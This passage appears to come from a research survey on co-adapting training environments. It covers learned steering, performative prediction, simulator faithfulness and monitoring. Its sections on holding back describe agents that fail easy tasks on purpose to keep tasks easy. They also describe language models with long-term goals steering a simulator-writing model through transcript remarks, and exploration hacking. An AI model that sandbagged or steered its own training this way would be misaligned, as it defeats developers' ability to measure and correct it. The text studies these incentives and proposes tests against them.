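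A short calculation is enough to answer this in the simplest case. If the agent gives half the time, half of all days begin with a gift and the average reward is 5.5. The table shows each reward and, in brackets, how far it is above or below that average.

| Today's choice | After a gift | After no gift | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give | 10 (+4.5) | 0 (−5.5) | −0.5 |
| Take | 11 (+5.5) | 1 (−4.5) | +0.5 |

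A gift reinforces whatever the agent does that day, whether it gives or takes, and a day without a gift discourages both choices equally. These effects cancel out, leaving a push towards taking.

The cancellation depends on today's choice being independent of whether the day began with a gift. This holds when one policy with fixed probabilities makes the choices on both days, but not when training pools results from different policies, because policies that give more often also have more days that begin with a gift. A method that only compares average rewards could then favour giving.

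An outer loop, a second process that selects among agents while they train, pools results from several updates. *Non-myopia stories* describes 100 stamp-collecting agents whose parameters an ordinary learning rule updates every 10 days. Every 50 days, the outer loop replaces the 50 worst collectors with copies of the 50 best. The learning rule responds only to the current 10 days, but the outer loop favours agents that do well over the full 50 days. Engineers who adjust a training setup until the results improve form a similar loop. Carlsmith expects most such loops to exert much weaker pressure than the learning rule.

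Training on fixed data avoids rewarding an agent for steering its environment, provided that developers also use fixed data to choose between saved versions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes training a predictor this way. Even if the predictor influences what future datasets contain, the current training run can't reward it for doing so. The paper acknowledges that choosing between saved versions by their effects after deployment would bring back pressure to steer the world. A co-adapting environment has no fixed training data, but developers can still use fixed tests to choose between versions of its agent.

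In continuous self-training, an agent's actions determine the data that trains its next version. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) argues that the value of an action therefore includes the improvement that comes from training on it. It predicts that such agents will develop ways of generating data that keep them adaptable, but does not show this experimentally.

### Failing on purpose to keep tasks easy

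The last two premises can fail even when the first two hold. For example, suppose an agent solves 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and its skills never change. It begins with easy tasks. Once its success rate in a round exceeds 50%, the environment gives it only hard tasks from then on.

An honest agent scores 0.9 in the first round and 0.3 in every later one. Another agent deliberately fails enough easy tasks to hold its success rate at 0.5, then tries its best in the last round. Over n rounds, they earn

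honest: 0.9 + 0.3(n − 1)
holding back: 0.5(n − 1) + 0.9

Holding back therefore gains 0.2(n − 1). Over ten rounds, it earns 5.4 instead of 3.6.

Training an agent on each round separately does not encourage this strategy, because the expected reward for a round does not include later rewards. Let w be the probability that the agent deliberately fails a task it would otherwise have solved. Its expected reward is 0.9(1 − w) in an easy round and 0.3(1 − w) in a hard round. A success rate of 0.5 in an easy round requires w = 4/9, but both rewards are highest at w = 0, so training lowers w in both kinds of round, though the effect is weaker in hard ones.

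GRPO gives the same result. If four of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has an advantage of −1, whether or not the failure was deliberate. Ordinary training would therefore tend to remove the habit of failing deliberately, even from an agent that started with it.

Suppose the developers credit every action with the total reward from all n rounds. The learning rule then reflects the incentive to keep tasks easy by failing on purpose, but the agent still has to find that strategy. Failing slightly more often lowers its reward and brings no benefit until its success rate in a round falls to one half. With ten tasks per round, an honest agent solves five or fewer only about once in 600 rounds. Failing at random would not work for long, because an agent with a true success rate of 0.5 still solves six or more of ten tasks in 38% of rounds, and one such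 round makes its tasks permanently hard. To avoid this, the agent would have to count its successes or aim for a lower rate.

Selection between agents could reward the strategy without any change to the learning rule. Suppose developers train several agents, each with its own difficulty setting, and keep the one with the highest score in the last round. They would choose the agent that held back and scored 0.9 over the honest agent that scored 0.3, even though the two are equally skilled and would tie if tested on the same tasks.

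A rule that also lowers the difficulty removes most of the long-run gain from holding back. Suppose tasks become easy again after any round with a success rate of 0.5 or less. The honest agent then alternates between 0.9 and 0.3, for an average of 0.6, which is better than a steady 0.5. Over ten rounds it earns 6.0, compared with 5.4 for the agent that holds back until the end. The best deliberate strategy is to hold back in one round so that the last round is easy. This gains a total of 0.2 over the honest agent when n is even and nothing when n is odd.

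The remedy would fail if the agent solved fewer than 10% of hard tasks, because its average from alternating would fall below 0.5 and holding back would again be the better strategy. The example also leaves out learning. In a real curriculum, an agent that stays on easy tasks may gain less skill, which makes holding back less beneficial in the long run.

### The origin of the idea

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's data that the system itself causes. Their main example is a news recommender that developers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can become more accurate by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict. Such a shift can also be desirable, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts. *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a 2019 workshop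 paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, presented an earlier version of the idea.

The 2020 paper distinguishes whether an incentive is present, revealed or pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would acquire the behaviour more often than chance. It is pursued if the learner behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the behaviour is too difficult or because other incentives are stronger. Krueger and colleagues therefore built very simple "unit tests" in which a learner should pursue any incentive that training reveals to it.

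#### Two unit tests

In the first test, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero. Its loss is the squared error, so the best prediction at any one step is zero for both. However, if the program predicts above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step instead of having variance σ². Predicting just over 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes σ² from it at the next step, so it lowers the loss in the long run if σ² is greater than 0.25. The intended behaviour is to ignore this effect and predict zero.

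In the second test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did last time.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0, and one that always defects averages −½. The discount factor is 0, so the learning rule should ignore future reward. An agent trained as intended should therefore always defect, and one that mostly cooperates fails the test.

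The learners passed both tests when trained with ordinary learning rules, a gradient method in the first test and a policy-gradient method in the second. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop originally designed to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners side by side and at regular intervals replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their learned parameters. With large populations, learners often failed both tests, although the performance measure had not changed. Failures became more common as the population grew and as the interval between rounds of copying shortened.

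Selection over a longer period is one explanation. A cooperator loses half a point once and then collects the benefit, so it scores higher if the outer loop evaluates it later. But learners also failed when copying happened after every step, and the outer loop scored only the last step of each interval. Krueger and colleagues suggest correlation as a second mechanism. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to be in the better row of the table.

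In an example adapted from the paper's appendix, five agents all cooperate and earn 0 until one starts to defect. It earns ½ at once, and the outer loop copies it over another agent. At the next step, the new defector earns ½ from its predecessor's cooperation, while the first defector earns −½. One step later, both defectors earn −½ and the three cooperators still earn 0, so the outer loop begins to replace the defectors. Defection keeps appearing but does not take over.

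Two further experiments separated the mechanisms. In one, the outer loop used a policy-gradient method to maximize total reward over the last T steps. Agents learned to cooperate to some extent when T was greater than 1 but not when T was 1, as expected if selection over a longer period produces cooperation.

The other experiment used no outer loop. The agent learned by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value. Because the discount factor was 0, each estimate was the average reward that had followed that action. These averages pooled data from the agent's whole history, so cooperation got much of the credit for rewards earned during cooperative streaks. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, and cooperation persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. However, this happened only when Krueger and colleagues started the agent in the cooperative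 state with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without such a start, it always learned to defect.

Evan Hubinger later released code to replicate part of the prisoner's dilemma experiment. The original results are average rates of cooperation, so they don't show how individual agents behaved. An average of 50% could mean that half the agents always cooperate or that every agent cooperates half the time, and these would call for different explanations.

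#### A simulated news site

The third experiment, which is closer to a real application, simulates a news site visited by several types of users. The recommender, a small neural network, chooses the top article for each visitor and predicts what they will click. Each time a type of user sees an article, its interest in the article's topic rises, and its loyalty to the site changes in proportion to its interest in the article. The recommender therefore affects both who visits and what they like, whatever learning rule it uses.

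This lets us compare mere influence with learned steering in one environment. Even under ordinary training, the audience drifted, and after a few hundred steps it typically consisted of a single type of user. With population-based training, in which an outer loop selected among 20 recommenders by accuracy, the recommenders became accurate sooner. The audience and its interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall.

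Population-based training produced more drift than ordinary training only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Among less accurate ones, it produced less. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can take advantage of the incentive. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed the added drift.

#### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, context swapping, which moves learners between parallel copies of the environment. With N learners and N copies, learner i spends step t in copy (i + t) mod N. If N is larger than the interval between selections, no learner visits the same copy twice before the outer loop compares the learners. A cooperator still loses reward by cooperating, but the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so the cooperator looks worse by comparison.

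Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour in both unit tests nearly to the level seen under ordinary training, and in every run it prevented Q-learning from settling on cooperation. With ten learners and selection after every step, however, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well on the simulated news site, and Krueger and colleagues conclude that other remedies are needed.

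The method also assumes that the copies do not affect one another and that the learners differ. Most loops that train language models update a single policy. If developers rotated that policy among many copies of an environment, the next learner in each copy would be the same policy, so it would still benefit from having steered the environment's updates. Training several policies with separate updates would avoid this, but would cost several times as much.

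### Predictors that change what they predict

A related field studies predictions that affect their own accuracy. For example, when a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers take that road and it fills up. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem a formal framework and distinguished between stable and optimal models. Performative reinforcement learning later applied that distinction to policies.

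Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, use a simple identity to separate learning from steering. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a possible replacement. Let D(φ) be the data that appear when φ is in use, and let Risk(θ, D) be the average loss of θ on data D. Then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term on the right is the new model's loss on current data, and the term in square brackets is the change in loss caused by the new model's effect on the data. Reducing the first term is learning, and reducing the second is steering. Suppose a new recommender would mispredict 30% of clicks by today's audience, but only 20% of clicks by the audience that remains after it drives away the users who are hardest to predict. The first term is then 0.30 and the second is −0.10.

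Retraining on the latest data minimizes only the first term. For the same reason, training an agent on each round separately does not push it to hold back. *Performative Power* (2022) contrasts retraining with optimizing a model for its loss after deployment, which accounts for both terms. A developer who deploys several models in turn and keeps the one with the best results is optimizing for both terms, even if each model came from ordinary training.

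Retraining can still influence the data strongly without any steering. According to a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues, repeated retraining settles on a stable model if

ρ = εβ/γ < 1.

Here ε measures how strongly the model affects the data, β how strongly the data affect the slope of the loss, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ρ, so at ρ = 0.5, ten retrainings reduce it at least a thousandfold. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict it. Much the same is true of the walking robot that takes only long strides.

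If the model affects the data abruptly, retraining may never settle. In one example, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is above ½ and 1 otherwise. A model that retrains only on the latest outcome alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever, and is wrong every time.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that a large class of learning rules avoids such cycles, however the data respond. These rules have no regret, in a different sense from the regret of a maze. Over time, the rule's average loss must come close to that of the best single model in hindsight on the same data. A random choice among all the models the rule has produced is then approximately stable. In the example, predicting the average of all past outcomes is enough. After the first few steps, the predictions are ½, 2/3,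 ½, 3/5, ½, 4/7 and so on, approaching ½.

The theorem offers some reassurance about runaway feedback. Its definition of regret also excludes any reward for steering, because it compares models on the data that actually appeared and gives a model no credit for better data it would have produced.

Work in this field also shows why steering is hard to detect from records alone. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies how to separate a prediction's effect on an outcome from the effect of the facts behind it. For example, a bank that charges risky borrowers more may cause some of the defaults it predicts. If the bank always makes the same prediction from the same facts, even complete records generally can't separate the two effects. Some randomness in the predictions makes it possible to separate them, provided the bank records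 its predictions. By the same reasoning, researchers who want to know whether an agent's behaviour changed its environment need a record of that behaviour and some random variation in it.

### Deliberate steering and language models

An agent that understands its own training would not need to discover a strategy by trial and error, which removes much of the objection to the fourth premise. It would still need a reason to care about later rounds. Carlsmith argues that training can produce such a reason by accident. A model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes could learn to want coins over all time, because the updates respond only to what happens within the ten minutes, and both goals may earn the same reward during training.

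Researchers have so far relied mostly on argument to judge how likely such goals are. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* argues that reinforcement learning favours models that seek reward within the current episode, though what a model learned earlier may favour longer-term goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other possible motives, such as wanting strong reinforcement for each action or wanting to be deployed. A model that wanted its behaviour to persist would have reason to care how its training environment changes.

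Ordinary training limits such an agent when steering lowers its reward, as in the difficulty example, but not when steering leaves its reward unchanged. Suppose a second language model reads transcripts and rewrites the simulator, as in EAU, but the agent's reward depends only on completing the task. A remark in the transcript could then lead the second model to write a more lenient simulator without lowering the agent's reward. Training on each round separately would neither reinforce the remark nor remove it, so an agent with a long-term goal could keep making such remarks.

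Language models begin their training on a fixed collection of text, which their predictions can't change. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that this is only partly true when the text includes the output of earlier models, and that the effect on later models is unclear. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, by an author of the 2020 paper, applies the prisoner's dilemma test to language models. Testing whether a finished model cooperates with its future self doesn't show whether training in a changing environment would teach it to. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on language models in 2025 or 2026.

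*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence on deliberate strategies. It found that language models made to explore too little during training can limit what that training changes. However, this concerns updates to the model, not to its environment.

Researchers could test directly for learned steering by running the difficulty example with language-model agents. They could train one group on tasks whose difficulty depends on each agent's own success, and another on tasks whose difficulty depends on a different agent's success. They could then repeat the experiment with an outer loop that selects agents by their last score. If only the agents whose own success sets the difficulty learned to fail easy tasks, that would be evidence of learned steering. To test whether the steering is deliberate, the researchers could tell a trained agent that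 its results no longer affect the difficulty and see whether it starts solving the easy tasks again.

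## What it means for a changing environment to stay faithful

A training environment can match its target in some respects and differ in others, and an update that repairs one mismatch can create another. There are four kinds of faithfulness to keep apart:

- Accurate next states: an action has the same consequences, with the same probabilities, as in the target environment.
- The same ranking of policies: whichever of two policies does better in the target environment also does better in training.
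- The same frequency of situations: tasks, starting conditions and hidden facts occur as often as in the target environment. States that the agent reaches through its own actions do not count here.
- The same standard of success: an attempt counts as a success in training exactly when it would in the target environment.

### One delivery robot and four flawed simulators

Suppose a robot delivers parcels along a pavement that is dry on 90% of days and icy on the rest. A careful policy delivers the parcel on 90% of dry days and 70% of icy days. A fast policy delivers it on 80% of dry days and 20% of icy days. Each simulator in the table has one flaw.

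| Environment | Careful | Fast | What the simulator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target environment | 88% | 74% | |
| The gripper drops half the parcels, though the real one never does | 44% | 37% | Accurate next states |
| A high kerb is missing | 88% | 92% | Ranking |
| Half of all days are icy | 80% | 50% | Frequency |
| A parcel left at the garden gate counts as delivered | 95% | 85% | Standard of success |

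The faulty gripper halves both scores, so the careful policy still scores higher. Extra ice also leaves the order unchanged, because the careful policy is better in both kinds of weather. The garden gate doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to pick the better policy. But with the gate, a company that requires 90% before it releases a robot would release one that reaches the door 88% of the time.

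The missing kerb causes all of the fast robot's failures on dry days, but it affects only one step in a journey of perhaps 200, so the simulator's next states are still more than 99% accurate. If next states, frequencies and the standard of success were all exactly right, the ranking would be right too, because together they determine every policy's score. A simulator can be accurate in those three respects and still rank policies wrongly only because "accurate" in practice allows small errors. The theorem on reversed rankings shows how small those errors can be.

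*World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) defines a world model by the three components that determine the score: dynamics, rewards and a distribution of tasks. Yang adds that earlier work often overlooked the tasks. In a co-adapting environment, different loops can make different components less faithful. Refitting a world model changes the next states it predicts, a level generator deliberately changes how often each task appears, and a loop that trains its own judge can change what counts as success.

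### Right order, wrong scores

Dann and colleagues rank possible requirements for a simulator from strictest to weakest. The strictest requires every policy to produce the same distribution of whole trajectories in the simulator as in reality. The weaker ones are, in order, accurate next states wherever relevant policies go, the right return for every policy, and the right value for only the best achievable return. They reject the last as too weak, since two environments can have the same best return but share no good policies.

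A world model that predicts returns incorrectly can still rank policies correctly if its errors are similar for all of them. Ariq and Ahmad (2026) tested this in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, using 45 policies for a simulated running cheetah and 45 for a simulated walking figure. The world models ordered about 98% of policy pairs correctly for the cheetah and about 90% for the walking figure.

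Despite that accuracy, the models were not safe to train in. Ariq and Ahmad took ten policies per task and trained them further against the frozen model. The policies' real returns fell by an average of 22 points for the cheetah, where they had originally ranged from 40 to 116, and 29 points for the walker, where they had ranged from 24 to 171. Predicted returns did not rise on average, so the policies got worse without the inflated score that usually accompanies exploitation.

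Video models of robots show similar differences. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports a model that ranked eight policies in the same order as a conventional simulator and came within seven points of each success rate. The comparison model underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. *GroundedDream* describes the opposite fault, in which a model trained mostly on successful demonstrations overrates weak policies. Either fault narrows the apparent gap between good and bad policies. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that agreement on familiar policies may not extend to one that visits new states, and a policy keeps reaching new states as it trains.

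### Accuracy and usefulness in text worlds

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates language models as text world models at three levels. The first, fidelity and consistency, covers whether single predictions are right and whether long simulated attempts would work in the real environment. The second, scalability and robustness, covers how more data, larger models and unfamiliar settings affect performance. The third, agent utility, is whether the world model helps an agent do better.

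The researchers trained small language models on up to 70,000 recorded GPT-4o attempts per interactive environment, including failed ones, and on 160,000 single tool calls. The table gives results for a seven-billion-parameter model. To calculate the consistency ratio, the researchers took the actions that agents had chosen in the simulated environment and replayed them in the real one. They then divided the success rate of these replays by the agents' success rate when acting directly in the real environment.

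| Environment | What the agent does | Next states exactly right | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household tasks | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | Science experiments | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | Quests in a text adventure | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | Online shopping | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | Single tool calls | 48.9% | Not applicable |

TextWorld has a lower accuracy than WebShop but a much higher consistency ratio, partly because exact matching marks a correct description wrong if it is worded differently. WebShop's search results are hard to invent, and GPT-4o's consistency ratio on WebShop rose from 0.56 to nearly 1 when simulated attempts began from real search results.

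#### Gains for agents

The world models helped agents in three ways. In WebShop, where a purchase ends the task, agents simulated the checkout first and bought only if the world model predicted success. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9% with up to ten such checks, and GPT-4-turbo's rose from 17.7% to 33.3% with up to two. In SciWorld, training an agent on 1,000 simulated successes worked about as well as training it on 1,000 real ones. Agents that learned to predict next states before reinforcement learning also reached higher final success rates, with a gain of 15% in SciWorld. That reinforcement learning took place in the original environments, so no policy could learn to exploit the world model.

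Li and colleagues conclude that these benefits depend on behavioural coverage, meaning the variety of behaviour in the training data. They compared a SciWorld model trained on 4,000 attempts by GPT-4o with one trained on 1,000 attempts by each of four agents. With the four-agent data, the consistency ratio for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which contributed to neither dataset, rose from 0.49 to 0.81, a difference of about eight tasks out of roughly 200. Across all four agents missing from the data, the average ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.91. The test measured consistency, not the agents' gains, so the link to usefulness is an inference, though a reasonable one.

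#### A reversed ranking at 98.6% accuracy

The SciWorld results also contain a reversal like the one caused by the missing kerb. Li and colleagues trained two world models, one from Qwen2.5 and one from Llama 3.1, and each predicted 98.6% of next states correctly.

| Agent | Real success | In the Qwen model | Same actions, replayed for real | In the Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.0% | 45.6% | 58.0% | 58.5% |
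| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.0% | 39.5% | 45.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 36.8% | 50.0% | 36.6% | 52.3% |

The Qwen model ranks GPT-4-turbo, the weakest agent, first. Its four-point lead over Claude could be chance, but the disappearance of Claude's real 29-point lead is hard to explain that way. Replaying the agents' actions in the real environment restores the right order, so the agents had mostly chosen as well or as badly as they would have in reality, and the model had underestimated Claude's results and overestimated GPT-4-turbo's. The Llama model gets the order right but shrinks the gap to six points. Both models have the same accuracy per step, so a developer could not have used that measure to decide which one to trust.

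### When a curriculum changes the odds

Level generators designed to provide useful practice show some situations more often than they occur in the target environment. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) calls this curriculum-induced covariate shift. It does no harm if the agent can tell which situation it is in. A driver who sees ice can slow down, however often ice appeared in training. The shift can do harm when relevant facts are hidden from the agent as it acts, because the best action then depends on how likely each possibility is in the target environment.

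In their example, an agent crosses several rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct, and nothing reveals which. The reward is 3 for a correct apple, 10 for a correct banana, and 0 for a wrong choice. If the apple is correct with probability q, the expected reward is 3q for the apple and 10(1 − q) for the banana. These are equal at q = 10/13, or about 0.77.

| How often the apple is correct | Always eat the apple | Always eat the banana |
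|---|---|---|
| 70% (target environment) | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 85% (a skewed curriculum) | 2.55 | 1.5 |

An agent trained under the skewed curriculum learns to eat the apple and then earns 2.1 in the target environment instead of 3.0. Each level follows the right rules and scores the choice correctly, but the levels appear with the wrong frequencies.

Choosing levels for high regret can skew the proportions of apple and banana levels. An agent that always eats the banana has a regret of 3 in apple levels and 0 in banana levels, so the generator favours apple levels. Once the agent switches to apples, its regret is 10 in banana levels and 0 in apple levels, so the generator favours banana levels. In the experiments, the correct fruit swung back and forth between apple and banana, and robust level replay, which trains only on selected levels, did worse than training on random levels.

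#### Correcting the lesson instead of the level

The simplest correction is to stop the curriculum from controlling the hidden fact. The generator still chooses the number of rooms, but the apple is the correct fruit in 70% of levels. This worked well for the fruit, which affects only the final reward. It works less well for invisible black ice, which can affect a car at every moment of the drive. If ice appears only at its natural rate, the agent gets little practice on it.

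Jiang and colleagues therefore let the curriculum choose icy tracks but change what the agent learns from them. Their method, SAMPLR, works as follows at each step:

1. The agent chooses an action from what it has observed on the selected track.
2. A second simulator copies the car's exact physical state and redraws the hidden ice at the frequency that the real odds imply, given everything the agent has observed so far.
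3. The second simulator applies the action, and the agent learns from the resulting reward and next state.

The agent thus visits unusual situations as often as the curriculum dictates, but learns the value of its actions under the real odds. The table shows average scores on tracks modelled on Formula One circuits, with the standard error over ten runs. In the realistic mix, about 6% of track sections have ice on average.

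| Ice in the test | Random tracks | Uncorrected replay | Replay with ice at its real frequency | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic mix | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% of sections | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% of sections | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% of sections | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |

SAMPLR does better in the rare, icy conditions and no worse in ordinary ones. The agent had seen too little ice under uncorrected replay, probably because clear tracks allow higher scores and therefore greater regret. A developer who assumed that a curriculum always overrepresents hard cases would have corrected in the wrong direction.

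The method requires the frequency of each hidden fact in the target environment and a simulator that can be reset to any state. Both were available in the experiment, as were the exact odds of each fact given the agent's observations. When the frequencies are unknown, Jiang and colleagues suggest estimating them from real samples.

A faithful environment has to get individual cases right as well as overall frequencies. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares language models playing shoppers with real purchase records. The simulated shoppers were too willing to commit. Telling them that they could lose interest cut the average bias from +0.24 to −0.04, but they then lost interest indiscriminately. The difference in bias between shoppers whose real counterparts bought and those whose counterparts didn't fell only from 0.304 to 0.285. A sales agent trained with these shoppers would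 meet about the right number of reluctant customers but learn little about recognizing them.

### Should a training environment be faithful at all?

Flight instructors simulate engine failures far more often than engines fail, and there is evidence that agents benefit from similar training. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents with vague or inconsistent users and with tools that failed or returned truncated or misleading results. The table shows an eight-billion-parameter model's average success on food-delivery tasks. The noisy test comes from *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which adds similar faults to existing benchmarks.

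| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| Without noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in up to half the attempts | 21.50% | 22.25% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |

Moderate noise helped a good deal in the noisy test and slightly in the clean one, while constant noise undid most of the benefit of training. The successful version kept every task's goal and left the task solvable. When computing advantages, it also compared noisy attempts only with other noisy ones, so that GRPO would not reinforce an attempt simply because its tools happened to work. The two papers share several authors and the same categories of noise, so the noisy test is close to what the agent practised. Real tools also fail, so adding failures may have made the environment more faithful.

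Training in an easier world can also help. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) altered Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout so that normally impossible moves occasionally happened, such as a ghost jumping to a square it could not legally reach. In several of their 60 game variants, agents trained in the ordinary game did better in the altered game than agents trained in it. The effect is named after learning tennis indoors, away from the wind. It appeared when both kinds of agent explored much the same situations. Training in the altered game worked better when the ordinary game left out situations that mattered in the altered one.

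The case for faithfulness is strongest for the environment's response to an action. *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity Enables Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Ultrasound Scanning* (2026) found that neither realistic images nor success in the simulator was enough to predict success on a real device. It also mattered that the relevant image features changed in the right way as the probe moved. Faithfulness matters even more when developers use the environment to choose between policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) attributes agreement between simulated and real robot tests mainly to the simulator's fidelity, and found that swapping the object in a task changed the policies' scores but not their ranking.

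What has to be preserved therefore depends on the departure:

- In a randomised world, the range of conditions has to include the target's, and any hidden fact that affects a decision needs its real odds, in the levels or in the updates.
- In a harder world, tasks have to remain solvable, success has to mean the same thing, and the added difficulty must not fall mainly on the best policy. As with the walking robot, even an error against the agent can teach the wrong habit.
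- In an easier world, the agent still has to meet the situations that matter, and nothing that works in training may depend on a missing rule.

An error that favours the agent usually breaks this last condition. A tennis player who practises on a calm court learns strokes that remain useful in the wind, but an agent trained on a booking system that doesn't enforce the approval rule learns to skip approval.

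### Faithfulness without a single target

A generator that keeps creating new games, websites or tasks has no single environment to match, so researchers have used three other standards for faithfulness.

One requirement is that tasks be solvable and consistent. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had language models write 500 websites with 6,842 tasks, and found an average of 12.4 defects per site. They distinguish broken structure, such as dead links; meaningless content; contradictions between pages; and missing steps that make a task impossible. Missing steps were less common than dead links or bad content but the most likely to block a task. Automatic checks and repairs raised the share of feasible tasks from 48.6% to 94.8%. While the agent trains, ordinary code handles clicks and scrolling. A generative component proposes changes to stored data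 only at marked events, such as placing an order, and a program rejects proposals that break the site's rules. These restrictions limit the errors in stored state that EnvSimBench measured.

Consistency can be checked without a target to compare the environment against, but an unrealistic environment can also pass. A simulated shop that never declines a card, for example, can be perfectly consistent. Consistency is also harder to check outside code. Li, Jin and colleagues note in their survey of agent environments that executable tests are difficult to write for worlds generated as images or video.

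Another standard is transfer to tasks not used in training. Zhang and colleagues report that agents trained on their repaired sites did better on WebArena, WebShop and MiniWoB++, a set of small browser exercises. Transfer measures what developers want, and it can reveal faults that nobody thought to check for. But the held-out tasks then become the target, and they may have gaps of their own. A good average is also weak evidence about any single environment, since useful practice on 400 sites can hide bad habits learned on the other 100.

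The third is human judgment of what is worth learning. *OMNI* roughly defines an interesting task as one that is worthwhile and sufficiently new, and leaves the details to a language model that has learned human opinions from text. *OMNI-EPIC* has a model judge interestingness again after the environment's code is written, by comparing the task with the most similar ones in its archive. Yang proposes a more direct source, deriving computer tasks from logs of what people do. But an open-ended generator is supposed to go beyond what people already do.

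The three standards of consistency, relevance and transfer to held-out tasks catch different faults. A task of sorting invoices in an invented alphabet could be solvable and do no measurable harm to transfer, so only a judgment of relevance would exclude it. A simulated shop that never declines a card could pass the consistency check and seem relevant. Held-out tasks would reveal the fault only if one of them included a declined card.

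## Monitoring an environment that keeps changing

If an agent's success rate rises from 50% to 80% in a fixed environment, the agent has become better at that environment, but in a co-adapting one, the environment may have become easier instead. A steady success rate can be just as ambiguous. GenEnv's task generator is designed to keep the success rate near 50%, so a steady 50% could mean that the agent is learning rapidly, that it isn't learning at all, or that the grading is broken.

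### Testing old and new policies in old and new environments

Developers who save versions of the policy and the environment can separate these causes by running both policies in both environments. Suppose an agent learns to book travel in a simulated booking system, which the developers update halfway through training. Its success rate is 50% before the update and 80% at the end of training. The table shows three ways this could happen.

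| Test | The agent improved | The environment got easier | The two fit each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy, old environment | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| New policy, old environment | 78% | 54% | 52% |
| Old policy, new environment | 53% | 76% | 53% |
| New policy, new environment | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If the agent improved, the new policy does much better than the old one in either environment. If the environment got easier, both policies score about 26 points higher in the new environment than in the old one. If the agent adapted to the changes in the environment, the new policy succeeds only in the new environment. This would happen if the update removed the check for a manager's approval and the agent learned to skip approval, or if the update added a useful search tool and the agent learned to use it. To find out which, someone has to read the attempts that succeed only in the new environment.

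The comparison is cleanest when the two versions differ only in the ways the developers intended. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) builds test environments for online shopping and airline booking this way. Each version starts from the previous one, keeps everything the developers did not change, and applies each change across the data, tools and tasks.

*COvolve* scores every policy in every environment, using 100 episodes for each pair. The newest policy often did worse in earlier environments, which testing it only in the latest one would not have revealed. Twenty policies and twenty environments make 400 pairs, or 40,000 episodes, although a developer who stores old results needs to test only 39 new pairs in the twentieth round.

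All these scores come from simulators. If the approval check was missing from the beginning, its absence inflates the results in both versions, and comparing them won't reveal the problem.

### The gap between simulated and real results

The most direct way to find such a fault is to run the current policy in the target environment and compare its success rate there with its rate in the simulator. A constant gap may be harmless because it does not necessarily change the ranking of policies, but a gap that widens from one policy to the next means that gains in the simulator are not carrying over to the target environment.

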